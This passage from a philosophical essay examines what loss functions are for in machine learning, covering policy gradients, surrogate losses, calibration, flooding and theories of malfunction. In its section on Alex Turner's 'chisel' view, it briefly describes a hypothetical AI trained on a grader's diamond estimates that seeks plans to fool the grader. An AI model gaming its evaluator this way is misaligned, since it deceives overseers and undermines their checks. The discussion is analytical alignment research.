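The slopes match only at the weights used to collect the data. After one step, the agent needs fresh tries, and OpenAI warns that lowering the loss further on the same batch may ruin performance even as the loss heads toward minus infinity. For example, suppose the buttons instead give rewards of −1 and −2, and the agent tries twice at p = 0.5. A quarter of the time, it will press the better button, the one with reward −1, on both tries. The loss on that batch is ln p, where p is now the probability of pressing the better button, and the computer can lower it without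 limit by moving p toward zero. The agent would then almost always press the worse button.

The tutorial states, "The loss function means nothing." On Cummins's theory, this is true of the loss's value, which doesn't help explain how the agent learns, but not of the formula as a whole, because the reward affects the weights through the formula's gradient.

Some practitioners reply that the formula is still a loss because it takes data and weights and is used to train a network. They consider having to collect new data at each update merely a nuisance. Cross-entropy doesn't measure a classifier's accuracy either, and lowering a loss often helps by an amount nobody can predict. For example, if a robot earns a reward only when every movement is accurate to 0.001, an update that halves its errors from 0.01 to 0.005 can lower the loss and leave the reward at zero.

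I think the reply is right about the formula's job, but it takes the comparison with cross-entropy too far. Each wrong answer from the spam filter has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so if the average is 0.01, no more than about 1.4% of the answers were wrong. A low policy-gradient loss doesn't limit mistakes in this way. In the first two-button example, the expected loss is 0.095 whether the agent presses the rewarded button 90% of the time or 2.6% of the time.

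### The loss as a chisel

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), by the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner, takes a similar view of losses in general. Turner criticizes a common way of dividing the problem of building an AI system that pursues the right goals. *Outer alignment* means finding a loss or reward function that would be safe for a system to optimize, and *inner alignment* means getting the trained system to optimize that function. This division assumes that the training signal should express the goal. Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't have to look like one. The loss's job is to "supply cognitive updates", which are changes to how the model processes information. This role is very close to a function in Cummins's sense.

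Turner has a practical reason for resisting the assumption. Suppose designers want an AI system to make diamonds, and they train it to care about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. The system then has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, so the designers need a grader that can't be fooled. Turner considers building one unnecessary and harder than the original problem. Turner would instead use the training signal to develop a system that cares about diamonds, even if the signal measures diamonds imperfectly. Turner also points to *shaping*, which animal trainers and AI researchers both use. A researcher might reward a robot for reaching toward a cup long before it can lift one, even though the goal is a robot that lifts cups.

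In an earlier post under the name TurnTrout, Turner separated four things people mean when they talk about losses: the computation that physically runs during training, the mathematical formula, a loss that "represents" a goal, and a model that wants a low loss. Turner would keep the computation and the formula, and stop saying that losses represent goals. Turner would instead have designers say how they want the system to think and act, and why training on a given loss would produce that.

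Two replies to that post defend the older way of talking. A commenter from ARC, an AI-safety research group, argued that asking whether bad behavior would receive a high loss is still useful. Gradient descent tends to correct behavior that gets a high loss, so if all bad behavior does, we need to worry only about failures of optimization and disasters that happen before the correction. A low loss in many training environments is also some reason to expect a low loss in new ones. The commenter wanted to see Turner's approach make better predictions about existing models than the rival method, which the commenter said generally works well. For a language model, that method predicts the best guess at the next word, judging by the training text and given what the model knows and how well it reasons.

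Another commenter considered a reward function that rewards a system exactly when it behaves as the designer intended. The commenter argued that replacing it with one that sometimes rewards the wrong behavior would only make things worse, so it seems fair to say that the original represents the designer's intention, even if the trained system ends up with the wrong motives. Turner answered that it would be clearer to say which bad actions get rewarded in which situations.

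In the two-button example, the reward and the loss are separate. The rewards of 1 and 0 represent what the designer wants, in the commenter's sense, but the loss doesn't, since it is lower for an agent that nearly always picks the wrong button than for one that picks each button equally often. Turner uses "loss" and "reward" more or less interchangeably, which hides this difference. The chisel comparison seems clearly right for the policy-gradient loss but more debatable for the reward it uses. The hinge loss both represents what the designer wants and shapes the model, which may be why people so easily confuse the two roles.

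### Too many functions

Artiga repeats a standard objection to Cummins, that on his account almost any contribution to a larger system might count as a function. In Millikan's example, rain helps crops to grow, so rain clouds would have the function of watering crops. Training has many similar cases. Computing the hinge loss warms the processor, which helps to heat the server room, but heating is not the function of the hinge loss.

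Cummins anticipated the objection with an example about the heart. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heart makes that noise throb. This is true, and it seems to give the heart the function of throbbing, but Cummins answers that such an analysis explains hardly anything. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organized in a complex way. Here sounds merely add up to a sound, so there is little point in talking about functions. The difference is one of degree, which he admits may be "philosophically disappointing".

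This answer handles the server room, where many small amounts of heat add up to a larger one. By the same test, the analysis of the training run is good, because each slope is simple arithmetic, the result is a filter that recognizes spam, and getting from the slopes to the filter depends on how the program organizes thousands of steps.

If the filter does better on new mail partly because training pushes the two classes apart, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe for the log-likelihood, then a good explanation of its ability to handle new mail will mention this widening of the margins. By this test, widening the margins is then also a function of the loss, relative to that ability, even if the filter's designer has never heard of the effect. On the intentional theory, it was only a by-product for that designer.

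The test doesn't exclude complex results that nobody wants. Suppose impatient users marked many newsletters as spam, and the trained filter now blocks newsletters that people have paid for. Explaining how training produced this ability would be just as intricate as explaining how the filter learned to catch real spam, and would involve the same slopes. The hinge loss therefore functions as a source of corrections in both explanations, and Cummins's definition provides no reason to prefer the one about spam.

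A natural remedy is to count only contributions to what the whole system is for. Cummins argued that this leads to a regress, because we would then have to explain what gives the system its function, presumably by finding a still larger system, and so on. For training runs, the regress stops quickly, because somebody started the run to get a useful filter. But then the designer's purpose determines which capacity matters, so the account now includes part of the intentional theory.

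Cummins doesn't need this remedy for his own purposes. He points out that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still say their wings have the function of enabling them to fly, because flight would still need explaining. Similarly, someone studying how networks learn can say that the loss supplies corrections without asking whether anybody wants the resulting filter. The objection matters when we ask whether the loss suits the job.

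### No room for malfunction

Cummins's definition requires a part to be capable of performing its function. A broken part isn't capable, so it seems to lack the function altogether, rather than have it and fail to perform it. Suppose a beginner puts the 0–1 loss into a recipe that uses gradient descent, intending it to supply corrections. It can't, because its slope is zero wherever the slope is defined. On Cummins's definition, supplying corrections is therefore not its function in that recipe, although it may have the function of measuring the result at the end. Artiga mentions a related difficulty with what Beth Preston calls *phantom functions*, which no item of the kind has ever been able to perform. For example, protecting people from the evil eye can't be an amulet's function on this theory.

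Cummins partly accepts this. In a footnote, he allows that if a designer meant a device to prevent accidents, we could in some contexts properly call that its function even though the device can't do it. He sets this usage aside because scientists mostly study things that have no designer, such as brains, or things whose real and intended functions may differ, such as complex computers. Training recipes seem to belong with the computers, since researchers have often found that part of a recipe does something other than what they had assumed.

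De Ridder offers two replies on behalf of engineers. The first is that an explanation of how a thing performs its function assumes that it can, so the explanation doesn't cover malfunction. De Ridder admits that this sounds like evading the question. The better reply is that a claim about function concerns what a thing will do *under normal circumstances*. De Ridder's CD player sometimes fails to play a disc for no apparent reason, but playing music is still its function because it would play the disc if nothing interfered. What counts as normal depends on the context.

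This account of malfunction works when something has interfered with a loss, like the bug that scrambled the labels in the earlier example. It is harder to apply when the hinge loss supplies its slopes correctly but suits the mail badly. If "normal circumstances" means whatever mail the filter's makers have, the loss never had the function of reducing errors on that mail. If it means the kind of mail on which people tested the hinge loss and found that it worked, we can say the loss is failing, but only by appealing to its history. So the question of what a loss must fail to do to malfunction also arises for the other theories.

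The system theory has reason to include standards as well as describe how things work. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate already use a notion of normal, proper function alongside a minimal one, and that neither is the notion Cummins originally defined. She holds that the normal notion can play a significant part in these explanations even if having such a function doesn't itself cause anything. Similarly, engineers debugging a training run compare its slopes and charts with those of a healthy run to help locate the faulty part.

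Millikan accepts two notions of function, proper functions and "Cummins functions", and thinks it pointless to argue over *the* correct analysis. Artiga's objection to counting an umbrella's function twice also applies to this view, but not in the case of the policy-gradient loss, whose two functions differ in content. The loss gives the run a slope that is correct for one step at a time, while people designed and copied it to get agents that earn more reward. An engineer whose agent has stopped improving recognizes from the missing reward that something is wrong, and analyzes the run to work out which part to fix.

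## Whether a surrogate's function is to track its target

The policy-gradient loss can improve an agent without measuring its performance, but it is an unusual case. The hinge loss and cross-entropy normally fall as a filter improves, so it is natural to think that agreeing with the target is what they are for. The argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose, copy and keep a surrogate because training on it serves the target.
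2. Training on a surrogate serves the target only if the surrogate tracks the target.
3. So a surrogate's proper function is to track its target.

People generally choose surrogates for the sake of the target, although some copy them out of habit. Whether a surrogate has to track the target to serve it depends on what "track" means.

### Four senses of tracking

A surrogate can agree with its target in at least four ways:

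- **Values.** As training goes on, the surrogate and the target rise and fall together.
- **Order.** Of any two models, the one with the lower surrogate loss does at least as well on the target.
- **Best model.** Of all the candidates, the model with the lowest surrogate loss does as well on the target as any other.
- **Direction of correction.** A small change to the weights that lowers the surrogate also brings the model closer to doing well on the target.

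If a surrogate and its target rank models in the same order, they have the same best model. But they can easily share a best model and still rank other models differently. Suppose two spam filters each sort the same 100 messages. Filter A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it makes no errors, and its average log loss (the cross-entropy) is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Filter B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 98 messages and 0.01 on the other two. The 98 right answers add about 1.0 to its total loss and the two errors add 9.2, so its average is 0.10, about a fifth of A's, even though it makes two more errors.

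Suppose there is also a filter C, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on all 100 messages. Its log loss is 0.01, the lowest of the three, and it makes no errors. C is therefore a best model by both measures, though they still rank A and B differently. Without C, the best model also depends on which measure is used.

Training on the log loss can improve a filter even where the loss ranks filters in the wrong order. At filter B, the slope of the log loss with respect to the score is −0.99 for each misfiled message and −0.01 for each of the others, so the two errors account for about two-thirds of the total push. If the weights can change so that those two scores rise without disturbing the rest, training will turn B into something like C.

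### What calibration guarantees

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proves the standard theorem about surrogates, which is that if a loss is *classification-calibrated*, then models whose expected loss approaches the lowest possible value also have error rates that approach the lowest possible value. A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever one class is more likely than the other, any score on the wrong side of zero leaves the average loss strictly above its minimum. For example, if 70% of the messages with a certain wording are spam, any score on the "not spam" side gives those messages a higher average loss than the best score would. For the hinge loss, a filter's error rate exceeds the minimum by no more than its expected hinge loss exceeds its own minimum. The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that the loss depends only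 on the margin, that the averages are over the true distribution of cases and not a sample, and that the filter may give any score to any message.

A convex loss, one whose graph never bends downward, is calibrated exactly when its graph has a single, negative slope at a margin of zero. The hinge and logistic losses meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex loss that fails it, equal to e^−2m for margins up to zero and e^−m above. This loss falls as the margin grows, but its graph has a kink at zero. If 40% of some group of messages are spam, the score that minimizes the loss is exactly 0, so minimizing it does not lead the filter to classify them as ordinary mail. A loss that always falls as the margin grows can therefore still be minimized by the wrong model.

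The assumption that the filter can give any score to any message matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that three-quarters of all mail is spam with one link, and the rest is newsletters with ten links. A filter scores each message as w times its number of links. If w is positive, the filter blocks all mail, including the newsletters, and is wrong 25% of the time. If w is negative, it delivers all mail and is wrong 75% of the time.

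| Weight w | Expected hinge loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.350 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 1.044 | 25% |
| −0.1 | 0.825 | 75% |

The hinge loss is lowest at −0.1, where the filter makes three times as many errors as necessary. Gradient descent from 0.2, with steps of one-tenth of the slope, reaches 0.025 and then −0.15, so two steps of training turn a fairly good filter into a bad one. This happens because each newsletter has ten links, which multiply both its loss and its effect on the gradient. The hinge loss is calibrated and the expectations are exact, so the problem is the mismatch between the loss and this narrow set of filters. A filter that could score one link at +1 and ten links at −1 would have no hinge loss and no errors.

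Later work has tried to close this gap. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives bounds for the particular set of models from which training chooses. The bounds relate how far a model falls short of the best in its set on the target to how far it falls short on the surrogate, and help to compare surrogates for a given set. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) explains that a guarantee that holds for all models may fail when the set is limited, because a loss can pass the calibration test and still not lead to the best model in the set.

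Calibration theory also concerns averages. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, points out that summarizing the losses in a different way can change the relation between surrogate and target. For example, some designers minimize the average loss over only the worst cases. A filter that is best by this standard on the surrogate may not be best by the same standard on errors.

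A surrogate can help because it differs from the error count. Bartlett and colleagues note that when the set of models is very rich, it is sometimes possible to prove a bound on the future error rate of the model that minimizes a surrogate on the sample, though no such bound is possible for the model that makes the fewest errors on the sample. A defender of tracking can reply that the target is errors on future mail, and that a surrogate measured on old mail may track those errors better than an error count on the same mail. This reply is fair, but it makes tracking depend on the sample and the set of models as well as the loss.

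### Early stopping and flooding

Early stopping has a purpose only because lowering the surrogate does not always help the target. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a 1990 paper by Morgan and Bourlard. Early stopping requires that the loss's corrections be good for a while, and it uses a different measurement to detect when they no longer are.

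Ishida and colleagues proposed going further and reversing the corrections. Their method, *flooding*, takes one line of code. It replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, where b is a flood level the user picks. If b is 0.1, a loss of 0.15 stays at 0.15 and gradient descent lowers it as usual. A loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and lowering that raises the original loss. The training loss then hovers around 0.1 while the weights keep changing.

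The team tried flooding on small artificial problems, including separating points on two spirals. They flipped some labels at random, trained for 500 passes through the data, and used held-out points to choose the flood level. The accuracies below are averages over ten trials.

| Labels flipped | Plain training | Early stopping | Flooding | Average flood level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.72% | 97.72% | 98.72% | 0.03 |
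| 5% | 89.94% | 91.37% | 93.90% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 82.38% | 84.48% | 87.64% | 0.24 |

The best flood level rose with the share of wrong labels. This makes sense, since a network can only get its loss close to zero on a mislabeled point by giving the wrong label a high probability.

The gains on standard image datasets were smaller and less regular. Without early stopping, flooding raised accuracy in nine of twelve setups, for example from 88.05% to 89.61% on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and learning-rate decay. It lowered accuracy slightly in two, and in the last the best flood level was zero, which is equivalent to not flooding. Several of the gains are a few tenths of a point and could be chance. The selected flood levels often still allowed the network to classify every training image correctly, so the harm apparently came from reducing the loss further after the training errors were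 gone.

One could object that flooding minimizes a different loss, |J − b| + b, which tracks the target better than J. Ishida and colleagues proved a related result. For a fixed model, if the flood level b is no higher than the model's expected loss on fresh cases, the flooded training loss estimates that expected loss at least as well as the plain training loss does. The estimate can improve because the plain training loss can be misleadingly close to zero, while the flooded loss cannot fall below b.

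The objection works for flooding because flooding's departure from minimizing J can be written as a formula, but early stopping has no such formula, since it depends on when the held-out errors start to rise. And if we redescribe every successful recipe as minimizing something that tracks the target, we learn nothing from the claim that surrogates work by tracking about the surrogates people actually choose.

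Holland reaches a related conclusion from theory, for margin losses in two-class problems. Some criteria for summarizing a surrogate loss always treat higher losses as worse, and optimizing them inevitably leads to the models with the fewest errors. Criteria that also penalize losses for being too low, as flooding does, can avoid this. They are useful when a designer wants something besides few errors, and in Holland's image experiments they gave a good balance between accuracy, the size of the weights and average test loss.

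### Training after the errors are gone

Although flooding suggests that a loss can do harm once a model gets its training examples right, a loss can also help at that stage. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the logistic loss on linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, when some choice of weights gets every example right. The loss can then always fall further, because larger weights give larger margins. The weights therefore grow without limit, but only their proportions affect the answers. Soudry and colleagues proved that with a small enough step size, these proportions approach those of the *maximum-margin* solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

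Although the logistic loss has no term for the smallest margin, its shape at large margins produces the effect. Its slope there shrinks roughly tenfold for every 2.3 units of margin. Suppose one message has a margin of 2 and another has a margin of 5. The slope for the first is about 18 times the slope for the second. If the weights double, the margins become 4 and 10, and the ratio becomes about 400. As the weights grow during training, the messages closest to the dividing line therefore get nearly all the influence. With the hinge loss, by contrast, all the slopes are zero once every margin is above 1, so training stops by itself.

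The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the shortfall in the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t). Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 cuts the loss to about a tenth but removes only about a quarter of the shortfall. So a model can still be changing in a useful way after its training loss seems to have stopped falling.

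The loss on *new* cases can meanwhile get worse. Suppose a filter gets nine held-out messages right with a margin of 3 and one wrong with a margin of −1, which gives an average logistic loss of 0.175. Doubling all the weights changes none of its answers but raises the loss to 0.215, because the filter is now more confident about its mistake. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with an image network trained on CIFAR-10:

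| Passes through the data | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The held-out loss more than doubles while the error rate falls by over a quarter, so Soudry and colleagues advise using held-out errors rather than the held-out loss to decide when to stop training.

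The table is weaker evidence for the benefit of training past zero error. Most of the improvement came while the network was still correcting its last training mistakes, and the error rate hardly changed between 2,000 and 4,000 passes. The theorem also covers only linear models and some restricted cases of deeper networks. Still, the effect clearly depends on more than the loss. A linear model trained with the same loss but a different optimizer, Adam, also reached zero training error but didn't approach the maximum-margin solution.

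### When a proxy beats the target itself

Nothing tracks a target as well as the target itself, so one might expect people to train on the target whenever it has a usable slope. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) tests a version of this expectation. An *assessor* is a model that predicts how well another model will do on a given case. In the paper's example, a company estimates each household's energy use and gives advice only if an assessor predicts that the estimate's squared error will be small. The assessor can learn to predict the squared error directly, or it can learn to predict another measure of error, in which case the company converts the predictions into squared errors.

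The team used twenty tabular datasets, ten with numerical answers and ten with classes. For each one they trained up to 255 versions of ordinary prediction models, recorded the models' errors, and trained assessors on those records. They then compared the assessors by how well their predicted errors ranked the cases. Each dataset counted +1 if the proxy route clearly won, −1 if it clearly lost, and 0 for a tie.

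One proxy was a *logistic error*, which is 0.5 for an error of average size, about 0.93 for one three times as large, and never more than 1. With assessors of one common type, it scored 8 out of 10 as a proxy for squared error and 3 as a proxy for absolute error. In the classification problems, training on the log probability of the right answer beat training directly on two other scores, one in 8 of the ten datasets and the other in 9.

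Better tracking can't explain these results. The logistic error and the squared error rank any two mistakes the same way, and a formula converts either one exactly into the other. The likely explanation is that a few huge errors dominate the squared version. A mistake ten times the average counts a hundred times as much, so a large part of the assessor's training goes toward rare cases that it may have no way to predict. The logistic version limits their influence.

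The proxies that did worst contained more information than the target. A signed error records the direction of an error as well as its size, but the signed squared error scored −9 as a proxy for the plain squared error. An assessor that can't predict the direction tends to predict a value near zero, because errors of +10 and −10 average to zero, and it then underestimates the size of the error.

This study is only partly about surrogates in the usual sense. The team varied the quantity that the assessor learned to predict, which is not quite the same as varying the formula that training minimizes. It graded the assessors on ranking alone, and the differences in ranking quality were smaller than the counts of wins might suggest. Still, the results are a direct counterexample to the idea that a surrogate is useful only to the extent that it agrees with its target.

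### What the theories make of the argument

Even if a surrogate must track its target in some sense, the argument doesn't show that tracking is its function. A can opener works only if its blade is harder than the can, but being hard isn't what the opener is for. Agreement with the target could similarly be a condition for a surrogate to do its job.

On the intentional theory, a loss's function depends on how people intend to use it. An engineer who compares two finished filters by their held-out cross-entropy intends the loss to rank them, so ranking is one of its functions for that engineer. The filter's makers, who decide when to stop training by counting errors, have no such intention. Houkes and Vermaas's theory also requires the engineer to be justified in believing that the loss ranks filters correctly. A calibration theorem gives some support to a claim about the best model when the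 choice of models is unlimited, but it doesn't support the claim that the loss correctly orders any two filters, to which A and B are a counterexample.

On the etiological theory, we need to know which kind of agreement led people to copy a loss. The best evidence concerns the corrections, which gave cross-entropy its early advantage over squared error on probabilities. If long training with the logistic loss also widened margins, this made classifiers better, and people copied the loss for the good results, then widening margins is one of its functions too. People need not have known about the effect, and Soudry and colleagues knew of no earlier study of it. In that respect it would resemble the totem pole's effect on group identity. But there is still little evidence that wider margins contributed much to the success of real networks.

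The system theory gives the most detailed answer, because different recipes rely on different kinds of agreement:

| How the recipe uses the loss | Agreement it relies on |
|---|---|
| To compute corrections | Direction, at the weights that training passes through |
| To choose between finished models | Order, among those models |
| To end the run at a fixed value | Values, around that point |
| To find its minimum and use the model there | Best model, in the available set |

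"Tracking" is then a label for several different contributions, and a recipe that takes only corrections from its loss doesn't need the rest.

### The recipe-based alternative

On a rival view, a surrogate's function is to yield good models when people use it as the recipe directs. This fits the practices better. If the recipe says to stop when held-out errors climb, it doesn't matter that the loss would be a poor guide after that point. If the recipe calls for flooding, the loss doesn't have to be a good guide below the flood level. The view also allows for the policy-gradient loss, whose value is meaningless but whose gradient is correct at the weights that produced the data.

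The formulation gives every ingredient the same function, because the optimizer and the labeled mail are also there to yield good models. Neander's rule of naming the most specific effect suggests that the loss has a narrower function, which is to supply corrections that, over the training the recipe prescribes, lead to a model that does well on the target.

The narrower version also helps with recipes that would succeed with almost any loss. A recipe might save the filter after each of 10,000 steps and keep the copy that makes the fewest errors on held-out mail. Even if the loss changed the weights at random, one of the copies might be tolerable, but that would be because the recipe selected it by error count.

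This version still requires some tracking. Corrections unrelated to the target could produce a good model only by luck, so the loss has to agree with the target in direction over the run as a whole. It doesn't have to agree at every step or after training should have stopped, and its value never has to be informative.

The two formulations can lead an engineer to different decisions, for example when choosing among the six saved versions of Soudry and colleagues' image network. An engineer who thinks the loss is for tracking the error rate, and chooses by held-out loss, will keep the version from 50 passes, which misclassifies 12.4% of new pictures. One who thinks it is for supplying corrections will count the errors and keep the last version, which misclassifies 8.9%. The last version is better if the target is few errors. It may be worse if users also rely on the network's confidence scores,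 because it assigns much higher confidence to its mistakes.

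## How a loss function can malfunction

If a loss is for supplying corrections that lead to a good model, it fails when training on it leads to a bad one. Artifacts usually start to fail because they have changed, as when a fan clogs, a wire breaks or a blade goes blunt. A formula such as max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin, cannot change in this way, yet training runs do go wrong because of their losses. Either a formula can malfunction without changing, or these failures are not malfunctions.

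### Failing and malfunctioning

Philosophers often use "malfunction" for any failure to perform a proper function, but some use it more narrowly. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) says that a car isn't malfunctioning when it won't start because its tank is empty, nor is a computer when it does nothing useful for a two-year-old. On Baker's test, an artifact malfunctions only if it fails when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions its designer had in mind. That function must also be physically possible. The cause can be damage, poor material or a bad design, as in the Ford Pinto, whose gas tank exploded on impact.

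In 2006 Maarten Franssen proposed a test for malfunction based on reasons for acting. Under this test, as quoted in *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015), a thing is a malfunctioning K if it has features that give anyone who wants the result of "K-ing" a reason not to use it for that. A corkscrew with a bent tip gives anyone who wants to open a bottle a reason to look for another corkscrew. The test is easy to apply to formulas, since a formula's features can also be a reason not to train on it.

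Floridi and colleagues think that Franssen's test doesn't separate malfunctions from ordinary drawbacks. Pollution is a reason not to drive, but nobody says that a car is malfunctioning because it pollutes. Counting only decisive reasons doesn't help, because a car with a horrible squeal is malfunctioning even if its owner still has good reason to drive it. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction instead:

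- **Dysfunction.** An item performs its function less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of items of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked wiper leaves the windshield streaked.
- **Misfunction.** An item can perform its function but also has a harmful side effect that it need not have. Certain Olympus cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

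Only an individual item can dysfunction, because it is judged by what one can expect of its type. If a model of ballpoint pen writes badly on most paper, each pen writes as well as one can expect of that model, and the fault lies in the design. Baker, by contrast, counts bad design among the causes of malfunction. A whole type can misfunction, however. One model of gas range cooked properly but scorched kitchen floors because it had no heat shield under the oven. Cars that pollute don't misfunction as long as people can't easily get comparable cars that don't pollute.

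Jespersen and Carrara (2013), in *A new logic of technical malfunction*, ask whether a malfunctioning thing still belongs to its kind, such as whether a corkscrew that can't uncork bottles is still a corkscrew. They distinguish two readings of "malfunctioning", which Toyoshima and Jansen summarize in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*. On the *subsective* reading, a malfunctioning corkscrew is a corkscrew, as a small house is a house. On the *privative* reading, it isn't one, as a forged banknote isn't a banknote. Toyoshima and Jansen think the choice between these readings depends at least partly on how we define the kind. For example, a smartphone that can't make calls is still a smartphone unless smartphones are by definition telephones.

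The privative reading suits formulas, because changing a sign in max(0, 1 − m) produces a different formula rather than a damaged copy of the original. But a programmer who finds a wrong sign in a library's hinge loss says that the library's hinge loss is broken, which still counts it as a hinge loss, so the subsective reading suits code.

### Software and formulas

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. All copies contain the same instructions, so none can be less reliable than the others unless something is wrong with the computer. If a scratched disk corrupts an instruction, the hardware has failed. If a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine, introduces an error, the fault is in the compiler.

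They also argue that a single copy of a program cannot misfunction. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and thousands of computers could no longer start. Every copy of the update had this effect, so there was no normal copy to compare the others with. A program can misfunction only as a type, and only by comparison with another possible program that does the same job without the side effect.

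De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this kind of argument treats software as self-contained and assumes that engineers completely control what the machine does. They argue that software is now too complex for anyone to find every fault, and that creating and running it involves many people and tools. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

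The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m) for margin m, provides a small example. Suppose a programmer writes it in a library exactly as textbooks print it, and a user later trains with 16-bit numbers to save memory. At a margin of −12, the computer has to calculate e^12, which is about 163,000. The largest number in the 16-bit format is 65,504, so the computer records infinity, although the true loss is only just over 12. The gradients soon become NaN ("not a number"), which ruins the training run. The programmer could have avoided this by using −m + ln(1 + e^m) for negative margins, which is mathematically equal.

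It is hard to say who made the error, because the programmer copied the formula correctly, the user chose a common number format, and the hardware followed that format's rules. De Haas and Houkes write on their website, Understanding Software (2025), that questions about what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it generally have no single, clear answer.

The formula itself is self-contained, whereas de Haas and Houkes think software is not. The logistic loss at a margin of −12 is the same number for everyone. So the argument of Floridi and colleagues works better for formulas than for the software they wrote about. A formula can't dysfunction, though it may still be able to misfunction as a type.

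The logistic loss's effect on confidence is a good candidate for a malfunction. In Soudry and colleagues' experiment, the image network's error rate kept falling while the network became far too confident in its remaining mistakes. The loss did its job but had a harmful side effect. This side effect also seems avoidable, since a technique called flooding keeps the training loss from falling too far. Anyone who needs reliable confidence scores therefore has a reason not to train for long on the plain logistic loss.

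But the alternatives have side effects too. The Baikal loss prevents overconfidence but produces underconfident probabilities. Floridi and colleagues discuss cases where each of two types has a side effect that the other lacks, and they judge both against a possible third type that has neither. Unless someone shows that such a loss exists and keeps errors as rare, the side effect is more like a car's pollution.

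### A slip in the code

The programmer whose hinge loss returned m − 1 instead of 1 − m made a mistake much like one that Floridi and colleagues discuss, in which a program meant to multiply two numbers adds them. They argue that only the design is wrong and that no copy of the program malfunctions, because every copy adds correctly.

A person who has installed a faulty hinge loss will compare it with the hinge loss in other libraries. Floridi and colleagues recognize that a type can itself be an item of a more general type. The faulty routine is a defective member of the type "routines that compute the hinge loss". Its installed copies are also members of the type "copies of this routine", and none is worse than the rest. Whether the error counts as a defect of the item or a design error therefore depends on which type we have in mind. Floridi and colleagues use the more general type only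 to explain misfunction, and they still hold that, strictly speaking, software doesn't malfunction.

On Baker's test, the routine malfunctions because it fails at something possible, even with a competent user in ordinary conditions. It also malfunctions on Franssen's test, because anyone who wants a hinge loss has a reason to get it elsewhere. Toyoshima and Jansen describe Jansen's distinction between *having a malfunction* and *being malfunctioning*. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction while it is parked, but it is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it and can't. Similarly, the routine has a malfunction from the day the programmer writes it and is malfunctioning whenever someone trains with it.

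The programmer is at fault. A simple test at a margin of 0 would have exposed the mistake, because the hinge loss there is 1 and the routine returns −1. The person who chose the hinge loss for the recipe did nothing wrong, and the user was entitled to trust the library, at least until the errors began to increase.

### One outlier

A correctly coded loss can still lead training astray. Suppose a spam filter is trained on ten messages, all spam, each described by a single number x. For nine of them x is 1, and for the tenth it is −20. The filter computes the score w × x and treats a message as spam if the score is positive. With any positive w, it gets only the tenth message wrong.

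| Weight w | Average hinge loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.550 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.06 | 1.066 | 1 of 10 |
| −0.05 | 0.945 | 9 of 10 |

The average hinge loss is lowest at −0.05, where the filter gets nine of the ten messages wrong. As in the earlier example of newsletters with ten links, gradient descent turns a fairly good filter into a bad one.

Switching to another standard loss wouldn't help. When w is 0, every margin is 0, so each message pushes on w in proportion to its x. The nine ordinary messages push w up with a total strength of 9, and the outlier pushes it down with a strength of 20. With any convex loss that slopes downward at a margin of zero, the training loss is therefore lower at some negative w than at any positive w.

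Two other changes would help. If the recipe limited x to the range from −1 to 1, the outlier would have an x of −1, and the hinge loss would be lowest at w = 1, with one error. Alternatively, the makers could cap each message's hinge loss at 2. The average would then be 0.2 at w = 1 and still 0.945 at w = −0.05, but messages with margins below −1 would no longer produce any correction.

On Franssen's test, the hinge loss malfunctions on these messages because its ever-rising line gives the makers a reason not to use it. But the same formula may work well on the next ten messages, and it is odd to say that something malfunctions and then recovers without changing. Franssen's test would also imply that an umbrella malfunctions in a hurricane.

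On Baker's test, whether the loss malfunctions depends on the conditions its designers had in mind. If they expected people to check their data for extreme values, training on these ten messages is like driving with an empty tank, and the loss fails without malfunctioning. Toyoshima and Jansen make a similar point about a car chained to a block of concrete. The car hasn't changed, and no car has the function of driving while chained. The hinge loss likewise supplies its usual slopes here, and nobody designed it to withstand every outlier, however large.

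Floridi and colleagues wouldn't call this a dysfunction either, since anyone who minimizes the hinge loss on these messages gets the same result. Most of the blame seems to belong to whoever wrote a recipe without a limit on x. But if x should have been 20 and the minus sign was a typo, the fault is in the data. With x corrected to 20, any positive w classifies all ten messages correctly, and the trained weight, −0.05, misclassifies all ten.

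### Wrong labels

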